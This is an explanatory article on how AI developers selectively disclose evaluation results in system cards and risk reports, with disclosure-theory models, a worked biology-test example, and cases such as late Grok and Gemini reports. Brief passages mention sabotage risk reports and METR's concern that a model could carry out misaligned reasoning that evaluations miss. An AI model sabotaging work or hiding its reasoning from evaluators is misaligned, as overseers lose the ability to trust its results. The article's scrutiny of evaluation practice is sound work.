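# Selective disclosure of evaluation results in AI system cards and model documentation

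## System cards and the choices made before one is published

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes alongside a new model, describing the tests run on the model, the results, and the safeguards around the released product. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish such documents under various names, and for most people outside those companies they are the main evidence of how dangerous a new model might be. The developer writes the card, picks the tests, usually runs them, and decides which results to publish. Disclosure is selective when the choice of what to publish depends on how the results came out or on the publisher's interest in them.

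### From model cards to risk reports

System cards developed from a shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. The proposal was a response to products such as face-recognition systems, whose higher error rates on darker-skinned women were discovered only after people had started using them. The card therefore listed the model's intended uses, the uses it was unfit for, the test data, and scores broken down by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. The paper included two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

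The model card template let developers tailor its sections, say little about training data if they had to, and withhold proprietary techniques. That flexibility was reasonable for a smile detector. The template also had no dedicated section for safety tests and risk assessments, an omission that *EvalCards* (2025) criticizes now that the models being documented are general-purpose.

The broader "system card" responded to a different complaint. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explained that models rarely work alone. The same image classifier might help flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, and a card for the classifier would describe neither. Meta's prototype covered the ranking of Instagram's feed. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* borrowed from both traditions. It covered usage policies, access controls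 and monitoring as well as the model itself, drew on more than 50 outside experts, and compared an early version with few safeguards to the version at launch. OpenAI also told readers that it had "cherry picked" the card's examples to illustrate particular harms, which made the model look worse rather than better.

Cards have since grown longer. The Claude 4 card had 124 pages, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200. Developers still use different names for these documents. Google DeepMind still uses "model card", and for Gemini 3 Pro it split the material among a short card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods. Anyone who found only the short card would learn that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels,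 but not how the company defined them.

Risk reports are the newest kind of documentation. Anthropic began with narrower reports on sabotage by its models. It still judged that its models fell short of the relevant danger threshold, but ruling that threshold out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company liked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first full one. A system card accompanies one release, but this report covered all the company's models, including those it ran only internally, along with its security controls and safeguards. It gave an overall level of risk for each kind of catastrophe, such as "very low but not negligible" for sabotage. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, points out that the two kinds of document overlap in threat models, test results and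 safeguards, and that the risk report adds a verdict on overall risk.

The company controls its own reporting from drafting to approval. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft the risk report, colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve it. Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review, but the policy requires it only in limited cases, chiefly when a report on highly capable models is so heavily redacted that the public could not judge its conclusions. Outside testers contribute to system cards, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September 2026 card itself.

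### What developers have promised, and to whom

Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, told the White House they would publish reports on significant new models, covering safety evaluations and limitations to the extent they could responsibly disclose them. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they implemented them, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

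Companies have also made their own promises. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, quotes two of them. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each category of danger that it tracks, and its reasons for deploying. Anthropic promised to release "key information" about evaluation and deployment, minus sensitive details. Under these promises, the companies decide how much detail to give about each evaluation and what counts as key. They have not always kept the promises, and laws in California and the European Union now require part of what they promised.

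Many people depend on system cards. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) lists policymakers, civil society groups, safety researchers, journalists and corporate customers who want assurance before they buy. McCaslin and colleagues stress governments, which need the evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. They add that accuracy matters most when a company releases a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, because the company often cannot take them back. Few of these readers can check a result by repeating the test, since the developer may have used a private version of the model or a private set of questions.

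### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a tendency when it gave an OpenAI model benign, borderline and high-risk biology prompts. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that could cause severe harm. The security firm Pattern Labs ran one by setting OpenAI's o3 model 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025).

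Red teaming is a looser kind of test in which people or programs try by any means to make a model behave harmfully. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked specialists in chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and other fields to probe it for dangerous answers.

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, tested earlier checkpoints of o3 than the one OpenAI released.

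Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, more computing time and repeated attempts. A model that fails a chemistry problem in one reply may solve it when a tester gives it a calculator and ten tries. For this reason, Samadi notes, OpenAI called the results of o1's tests for dangerous capabilities a lower bound on the risk.

Much of that help reaches the model through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test. A harness can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes evaluations that ran Claude Fable 5 inside Anthropic's own coding harness. When the safety filters flagged a prompt, the harness automatically sent it to an older, weaker model, so some of the answers came from that model.

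A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. If a model crosses it, the company commits to maintaining filters on the model's use and security controls against theft of its weights.

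### One biology test, from plan to revision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Its biologists write 200 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and a panel of virologists gets 55% of them right. The company and its figures are invented, but most of the choices it faces resemble those behind real cards.

If staff expect an embarrassing score, the developer could decide not to run the test. This is the easiest form of selective disclosure, and outsiders have almost no way to notice it. Developers also drop tests for innocent reasons. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had retired two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models' scores had bunched near the top. Developers also choose the form of the questions during planning. For o3, OpenAI turned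 a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols into an open-ended one, which made it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but readers can follow them only if the developer documents them. Developers should also write down during planning which score would count as alarming, because skipping this gives them more discretion at every later step.

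Next, the team picks a checkpoint. Suppose the launch version, which has learned to refuse dangerous requests, declines most of the questions and scores 12%, while a "helpful-only" version without those refusals scores 52%. The 12% is accurate, but it reflects the safeguards, and someone who gets around them will be using a model capable of scoring 52%. McCaslin and colleagues describe publishing only scores with safeguards applied as a kind of selective disclosure. The other risk is that the report covers a different version from the one the public gets. Anthropic says it tests the final snapshot by default, and it notes which configuration each section used. OpenAI was less exact in one part of its o3 work. It gave red teamers several checkpoints over time and pooled the results, so those figures don't describe any single version.

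Developers also choose how much effort to put into each test. The 52% came from quick answers without tools. With a literature search and longer reasoning, the same model might reach 61% and score higher than the virologists. Testing effort is uneven when a developer tunes its model hard for the coding scores in its launch announcement but barely at all for the virus test. The right amount of effort depends heavily on the purpose of the test. In the August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI measured safety behaviour, such as responses to disallowed requests, at the lowest reasoning setting because most usage happens there. That is a fair way to measure what ordinary users encounter, but it would be a poor way to measure what a patient attacker could extract.

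A model's answers vary between runs, so the team runs the quick version five times and gets 48, 51, 52, 52 and 57%. The 57 looks odd, so somebody investigates, finds a badly configured tool and repeats the run. Repeating it may be justified. OpenAI, for example, corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, after discovering a misconfiguration. But the process is biased if nobody would have investigated a surprising 48. A team that looks for faults only in unwelcome results will drift toward welcome ones, even if nobody lies. This is one kind of analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose runs, metrics, settings or thresholds after seeing results.

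Developers have the same freedom when they choose a metric. If the 57 is kept, the average of the five runs is 52%, below the virologists' score, while the best run is above it. Developers could also report pass@5, the share of questions that the model gets right at least once in five attempts. If the model has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a question that it gets right three times in ten, five attempts raise that chance from 30% to about 83%. The average is the appropriate figure for an attacker who can't recognise a good answer, because extra attempts only help someone who can. McCaslin and colleagues ask for representative statistics such as the mean and maximum, plus the number of runs and the uncertainty, which makes it harder to report only the most flattering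 number.

The team then interprets the score. It may call 52% "below expert level", or decide that the questions were too easy for the result to mean much. Playing down an awkward result and moving the threshold after seeing the score both happen at this stage, and they can be hard to distinguish from sound judgement. Anthropic's September 2026 card has a real example, from a test of running influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are reasonable, and Anthropic published them, so readers can disagree. But the company knew the targets were simulated before it ran the test, and it would help to know whether it had decided in advance how to interpret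 such a score.

Some of the virus questions would teach a reader something dangerous, so the developer redacts them. It may also replace the score with a summary without numbers, saying only that the model performed worse than experts. Anthropic's policy permits redaction for public safety, privacy, legal compliance and intellectual property, and the last of these could cover a lot. The company also commits to disclosing that each redaction exists, and the contents page of its February risk report lists an appendix with only a note that it has been redacted in place of a title. For details that really are hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend an attestation, in which an independent body sees the withheld material and the developer publishes that body's statement.

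The developer can publish the report on launch day, some weeks later or never. A missing report withholds every result, and a late one withholds them all until it appears. Bad faith may be the reason, but McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and outside testers working under intense time pressure on commercial schedules, and that pressure alone may explain a thin or late report.

A developer can also correct an error, add a section or delete a chart after publishing a system card, and if it does so without notice, the original claim disappears. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of the GPT-6 Astra card, which records the HealthBench correction and the removal of a comparison plot that OpenAI thought confusing. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so even with the log, the same model name can have different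 scores in different cards. For the invented virus test, suppose the company first printed the best run, 57%, and later replaced it with the 52% average. Unless a log recorded the change, only someone who had saved the old page would know that the model had ever beaten the virologists and could ask why the score was replaced.

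## What counts as selective disclosure and what a missing result shows

Readers can't tell from the page why the hypothetical company replaced its best run's score, 57%, with its average, 52%. If the company reports averages for all its tests, and would have done so here however the average compared with the virologists' 55%, the correction was routine. If it switched because 57% beat the virologists and 52% did not, it was disclosing selectively.

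### A definition and its neighbours

Disclosure is selective when a different result, or a different guess about the result, would have led the developer to publish something different. For example, disclosure is selective if the developer left out a score but would have published a different score from the same test, with the test's quality and cost unchanged. It is also selective if staff skipped a test because they expected to dislike the result. Selective disclosure isn't necessarily dishonest, and the developer may have had a good reason for it.

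In finance, "selective disclosure" refers to a firm's choice of whom to tell, as when a company briefs a few investors in private (Jorgensen, Li and Melumad, 2022, *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness*). That definition covers a developer that gives a government institute its full results and the public a summary. The definition used here covers that developer only if the results influenced what it left out of the summary.

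Several other practices resemble selective disclosure, but they don't depend on the results. A start-up that can afford only two tests and publishes both has tested incompletely, and its report may be nearly useless, but nobody chose the contents by looking at the scores. A company that has always given every test one line, whatever the outcome, is practicing uniform brevity, which readers can fairly criticize on other grounds. A justified redaction removes details for a reason that would apply whatever the score. For example, a developer would black out the name of a virus in a test question whether or not the model answered correctly.

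Fabrication, unlike selective disclosure, means publishing something false. Two of the corporate scandals that McCaslin and colleagues list as warnings for the AI industry illustrate the difference. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, so the figures were wrong. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years while patients went on taking it. The Merck case is closer to what critics suspect in system cards, and it shows that withholding data can do as much harm as publishing false data.

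A developer can also mislead readers while publishing every evaluation result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which an organization appears safe because it discloses a lot or meets formal metrics that do little for actual safety. Publishing every result from irrelevant tests would fit that description.

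### Four hard cases

The definition is easy to apply when a developer hides a bad score and admits why. These four invented cases are harder.

A developer might drop a hacking test because its last three models scored 96, 98 and 97%, and the remaining differences are mostly noise. Dropping a saturated test is normally good practice, but a high score on this one indicates a dangerous ability, so the new card omits the clearest evidence that the model can hack. The developer isn't being selective if it also drops tests on which its models keep scoring 3%, which distinguish between models just as poorly but make them look much safer. It should still say that it dropped the hacking test and give the last score, because otherwise readers may take the missing result to mean that there is no cause for concern.

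Another developer's model scores 71% on the virus questions, well above the virologists. Two days before launch, a manager asks whether the test is good, and a biologist finds that 30 of the 200 questions are ambiguous. The developer leaves the test out. The biologist's criticism is correct, but the omission is still selective because nobody would have looked for ambiguous questions if the model had scored 20%. The developer could have rescored the other 170 questions and published both scores along with the criticism.

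In the third case, a company has always published scores for its safety tests. A new model does badly on several of them, and the company switches to a format that gives every test a one-line verdict. This is also selective disclosure, because the company chose the format in response to the results. Readers can detect it only by comparing the new card with the previous one, since the new card is equally brief about every test.

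Finally, suppose a model finds a way to get an order for dangerous DNA past a supplier's screening. The developer would have published the result if the model had failed, but it withholds the success because the announcement alone might prompt people to try the same thing. This is selective disclosure by the definition, because the developer's choice to publish depended on the result, but it may also be the right decision. Selective disclosure and justified redaction overlap when the result itself is dangerous, and an outsider can't distinguish this developer from one that is hiding an embarrassing result.

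All four classifications depend on motives that only insiders know. Readers usually see only that a result is missing and have to decide how much that should worry them.

### Why silence might reveal bad news

In 1981 two economists argued that readers should assume the worst about undisclosed information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may label the box or leave it blank, but can't lie. A seller with three apples would gain by promising at least three, because buyers would otherwise fear that there were fewer. Buyers can therefore conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. A label that promises at least six apples means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven.

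The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose that developers' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that higher is safer, and that nobody publishes. Readers assume a score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once they do, the remaining developers average 25, and everyone above 25 has a reason to publish. The next average is 12.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. Grossman showed that it doesn't require competition or past dealings between buyer and seller, so it can apply to a new AI model that only one company sells.

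In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can be as vague as he likes but cannot lie. At equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

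This argument depends on some premises that system cards satisfy poorly. If it held for AI developers, reporting rules would be unnecessary, because the market would penalize developers for every missing result.

The sender must be unable to lie, a premise that holds only roughly for AI companies. Grossman assumed that buyers could check any statement after the sale at no cost, so an honest seller would guarantee its statements. A company that invents a score risks being exposed by its own staff, but few readers can repeat the test to check the score.

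For unraveling to be complete, publishing must also be free. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces models with a fixed disclosure cost to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of five points in the example above, unraveling stops at a score of 10. Developers who stay silent then average 5, and a developer with a score of exactly 10 gets 5 whether it stays silent or publishes and bears the five-point cost.

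A disclosure cost doesn't always protect silent firms from suspicion, however. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can survive when extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because readers then think so poorly of silent firms that most firms will pay to distinguish themselves. They also argue that outsiders rarely know a firm's cost. When they fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found many negative surprises, which a single fixed cost would have ruled out. A developer that publishes some bad news may have had a low cost of disclosing it, and could still be withholding other bad results.

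To interpret a missing result, readers must know which way the sender wants to sway them. This is obvious when someone is selling apples, since buyers prefer more of them. It is less obvious with a hacking test, where a high score may alarm a regulator and attract a security firm looking for a capable tool. OpenAI even told readers that it had picked examples that made GPT-4 look worse. When a dangerous capability score is missing, readers therefore can't be certain whether it was embarrassingly high or low.

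Readers must also draw the harsh conclusion from a missing result and act on it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information and the other had to guess it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Withholding worked because many of the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted their partners' reactions accurately on average, so they had good reason to expect withholding to work.

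The stock market provides some of that feedback, but investors can underreact too. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models share prices that don't fully reflect what a company's silence implies. Investors then treat silence as better news than it is, so companies feel less pressure to disclose and disclose less. System cards may get even less of this feedback. A customer who wants help with coding won't necessarily pay less for a model because its maker omitted a virus test, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

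Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* observations. The salesman shows the best *k*, and a sensible buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. Someone who sees eight scores in a launch announcement could reason the same way about the scores the developer left out, if they know there were others.

### When nobody knows whether the result exists

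That condition matters most. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledged that his main result depended on an even stronger assumption, that buyers could verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that a future model could make the number of observations random and impossible to verify, but he did not explore that case.

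In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One answer, as Bertomeu and colleagues describe it, is that managers who have no information can't prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can therefore pretend to have no information.

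In this model developers with good results publish, and developers with bad results hide among those that never ran the test. The dividing line depends on how many never ran it. Let *q* be the chance that a developer has no result, *m* the average score, *F*(*x*) the share of scores at or below *x*, and *t* the lowest score that a developer publishes. When publishing is free, the equation that Bertomeu and colleagues give for this kind of model reduces to

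*q*(*m* − *t*) = (1 − *q*) × the integral of *F*(*x*) from the lowest possible score up to *t*.

For scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the right-hand side is (1 − *q*)*t*²/200. If half of developers have no result, *t* is about 41, so a developer that has run the test can withhold any score below 41, and readers who see no score will guess 41. If only a tenth have no result, *t* falls to about 24. Developers can therefore withhold bad results even though readers in this model are perfectly rational. As *q* approaches zero, so does *t*, and unraveling returns.

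A developer usually runs many tests, which gives it more room to choose what to report. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unraveling fails whenever readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it lacks evidence. In one example, a trader has a record from a private trial period of unknown length. A trader with many poor returns can show part of the record and pretend that the trial was short. Similarly, readers can't distinguish a developer that ran ten safety tests and reported the best six from one that ran only six.

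Real companies don't follow a strict cut-off, so it is useful to work with rates instead. Suppose that 20% of models would do badly on a certain safety test, and that developers publish 90% of good results and 30% of bad ones. These figures are invented. Suppose also that every developer runs the test. The chance that a silent developer has a bad result is then

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22, or about 64%.

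Given the missing result, the chance that it was bad is more than triple the original 20%. The increase comes from the gap between the two publication rates. If developers published good and bad results equally often, a missing result would leave the chance at 20%, so a uniformly brief report gives little reason to be suspicious about any one test.

Now suppose that developers test only half of their models, for reasons unrelated to how the models would do. Most developers that publish no result then have none to withhold. The table applies these assumptions to 1,000 models. The last row assumes instead that staff can often guess how a model would do, so developers test 60% of the models that would do well and only 10% of those that would do badly, which is still 500 models in total.

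| Who runs the test | Silent, would do badly | Silent, would do well | Chance that a silent model would do badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| Half, at random | 170 | 440 | 28% |
| Half, avoiding likely failures | 194 | 368 | 35% |

In the second row, silence raises the chance of a bad result only from 20% to about 28%. Even that overstates the case for accusing a silent developer, because only 70 of the 610, about 11%, hold an unpublished bad result. Another 100 have models that would have failed a test nobody ran. A journalist who wrote that a silent developer was probably hiding a bad result would be wrong about nine times in ten, but a cautious customer would still be right to worry a little more because of the silence.

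Evidence about whether a developer ran a test can therefore be more useful than further speculation about its motives. The 64% figure is closer to correct if the company's safety framework promises the test or its previous three cards reported it, but readers can infer almost nothing from a missing result if an outside critic only just proposed the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, would have developers address this "file-drawer" risk by explaining what limited publication and whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it. A public register of planned tests would also make missing results more informative, since readers would know which results to expect.

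### Good reasons to withhold, and how far they go

Developers can defend withholding some information about their evaluations, and their case is stronger than critics sometimes acknowledge. But most of their reasons justify withholding questions or methods rather than scores.

The most serious reason is that publication could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues would not want a public report to explain, for example, how to acquire chemical or biological weapons or complete a critical part of an attack, or to give little-known details about specific pathogens. No sensible reporting rule would require a developer to publish these details, but a developer can remove them and still publish much of the rest. In a sample entry that McCaslin and colleagues wrote, black bars cover the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps. Readers can still see that the question asked for a detailed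 protocol and was about average in difficulty for the test, and they can see roughly how long the hidden parts of the answer were. The score itself is seldom dangerous, except for a result like the DNA order above, where knowing that the attempt succeeded could attract people who would otherwise not have tried.

Test questions can also leak into training data. Once a developer posts its questions online, later models may learn the answers, and a high score will then reflect memory instead of skill. This is a strong argument for keeping most questions private, but it doesn't apply to the number of questions, how often the developer ran them or how the model scored. *Evaluation Cards* mentions partial remedies, including canaries and cryptographic commitments. A canary is a distinctive string of characters placed in test files so that developers can find those files and filter them out of training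 data. A cryptographic commitment can be a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The hash doesn't indicate whether the questions are good, but a developer that publishes it before testing can later prove to an auditor that it didn't swap the questions, without showing them to anyone else.

Trade secrets are harder to assess, because companies can stretch the category. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that promises to publish evaluations while protecting "commercially sensitive information". Dye defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure could alter a firm's future earnings (*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*) or, similarly, anything whose disclosure reduces the present value of its cash flows (*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*). An embarrassing safety score could meet both definitions, since customers might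 go elsewhere. These definitions suit a theory of what firms will do, but they don't establish what a developer is entitled to hide. A better test is whether the harm would come from competitors copying the information or from customers and regulators learning it. Only the first kind of harm justifies secrecy, so a developer could withhold a training technique but not a failure rate.

Lack of time is a weaker reason for omitting a result than it sounds, because the developer has already run the test and only has to write it up. When McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers for their own reporting standard, they found that a few sentences were often enough. Lack of time also can't explain why the omitted results were the bad ones. Staff do prepare these reports under launch deadlines, and requiring a polished chapter on every trial run would waste their time. A stronger objection is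 that they may stop running exploratory tests if they have to publish all of them. That risk is a reason to let developers report rough trials in a line or two.

Weak tests can also mislead people. A test with broken questions or an overgenerous grader may produce an alarming score, and more people will see the score than the explanation, so leaving the score out might give the public a more accurate picture. But weak tests also produce reassuring scores, and a developer has little reason to check those for faults. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how strongly a score counts for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they set the relevant ranges before running the test. A developer that doubts its test can publish this information and its doubts next to the score. Readers may still overreact, but they will be able to examine the result.

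### Attestation

McCaslin and colleagues accept attestation in place of publication for details that a developer has to keep private. In attestation, someone independent sees the withheld material and states what it shows.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a detailed example of an outside review of redactions. In the report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. According to the review, Anthropic gave METR the text with and without redactions. METR judged how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ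 between generations. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and METR agreed that the details could help attackers or competitors.

METR also identified which redactions mattered to its conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR asked Anthropic to summarize the hidden material, and the final report stated that METR had received it. This is much more useful than a general assurance that the redactions were reasonable, because readers know where they are relying on METR's word.

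Later attestations vary in detail. METR again read an unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says in one sentence near the top that, except where noted, none of the companies withheld anything further that was important to METR's conclusions. Such a sentence is enough for a reader who trusts METR, and it would be a reasonable minimum for any outside review.

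An attester has to be free to disagree with the developer. In 2025 METR agreed that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 was low, but objected that the model could in theory do significant misaligned reasoning that the evaluations in Anthropic's report would not make obvious. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of its models automating research in May 2026. It published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and said it would update the review again if the final changes materially affected its opinions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement that would protect this freedom, in which the developer gets a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, and the evaluator keeps editorial control. The paper also warns that without a public account of a review, outsiders can't judge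 its scope or quality, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix what the reviewers found.

Attestation still requires readers to trust somebody. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should have to trust an evaluator such as METR only not to lie. On the difficult scientific questions, Cotra argues, they should see enough evidence to judge for themselves. Publishing evidence also exposes weak or overly friendly evaluators. Cotra concedes that limited staff time and intellectual property make full openness impossible. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

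A reviewer who compares a redacted report with the full one can vouch for the redactions, but the comparison won't reveal a test that was left out of both. METR partly addressed this in 2025 by questioning Anthropic's staff and sending the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, though it couldn't publish the answers. To make a missing result informative, the reviewer would need to see a list of every relevant test the developer ran. In the worked example, if the reviewer stated that the developer hadn't run the virus test, and that the reasons were unrelated to the likely score, the reader's estimate would fall from 28% back to 20%. If the reviewer stated that the developer had run the test and withheld the score, the estimate would rise to 64%, unless the reviewer also said what the score showed.

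## Models released without a safety report, or with a report on a different version

When a developer releases a model without a safety report, readers usually don't know which tests were run or what the results were, but they can see that the report is missing. Some developers publish the report only after people have started using the model. Others publish it on launch day, but base it on tests of an earlier checkpoint, or of a weaker configuration than the one on sale. This mismatch is harder to notice because the report appears on time and seems to name the right model.

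### Missing and late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. On April 2, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A week later there was still no report, and Google hadn't said whether British or American government testers had seen the model. Google published a card later in April. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the product.

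Google's statement ruled out the most innocent explanation for a missing result, which is that nobody had run the test. Slow work on the report could still explain the delay as well as unfavorable results could.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no report and no promise of one. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a card existed and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. Hendrycks said it had run dangerous capability evaluations, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards.

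xAI did publish a Grok 4 card later, so the report was late rather than missing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for a successor model, includes some of Grok 4's scores. Grok 4 got 55% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, against a human baseline of 22%. Policymakers read safety reports for results like this one. It wouldn't have shown that Grok 4 was unusually dangerous, though, since xAI describes its models' biology and chemistry scores as broadly similar to those of other leading models.

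In 2026 the company continued to publish model cards after releasing the models. It dated the Grok 4.20 card April 7, when the model was already available in its web and mobile apps. By the summer the company was called SpaceXAI, and it launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The newsletter *Model Drop* noted that Grok 4.5 had no card, although the company had published cards for Grok 4 and 4.1. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reported that before the card came out, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken a California transparency law. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 is dated July 14.

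The Grok 4.5 card is detailed and came out only six days after the model, but customers and attackers could use the more capable model during that time, before anyone outside the company could read its scores. The card reports that Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, up from 54% for Grok 4.20. With the usual safeguards off, it scored 80.4% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can build working exploits for known software flaws.

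OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and never intended to publish a safety report on it. Fortune reported that the company called it "not a frontier model", in contrast to its own reasoning models, such as o3. This is a reasonable argument for not reporting on dangerous abilities, because if a stronger model was tested and fell short of a threshold, a weaker one probably would too. It is a worse argument for not reporting on behaviour, because a weaker model may be easier to talk into breaking its rules.

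Google made a similar choice when it said it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that Google might then stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behavior, so a family report that is accurate about the original model could mislead customers who use a fine-tuned version.

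### Reports on an earlier checkpoint

In December 2024 OpenAI published a system card alongside its o1 model, and readers saw that o1 had scored worse than its preview version on several tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that didn't follow instructions as well. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a commentary from that month, reproduces the exchange and objects that the card presented the results as o1's.

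Roon said that rapid progress now forced OpenAI to write more of these cards, and that the evaluations were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous rather than to show off their abilities. That defence works if the tested checkpoint is at least as capable as the released model. But Roon said the released model was better, so a reassuring score for the checkpoint didn't show that the released model would have passed. If the checkpoint was far below the threshold, the released model might easily have passed too, and OpenAI could have explained that in a sentence or two. The commentary's author asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer more than two days later.

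Some mismatch is hard to avoid when outside testers need time and the developer is still training the model. OpenAI handled this better in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints between April 2 and 9, and OpenAI released the model on April 23. The card states that those checkpoints differed slightly from the released model and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final one.

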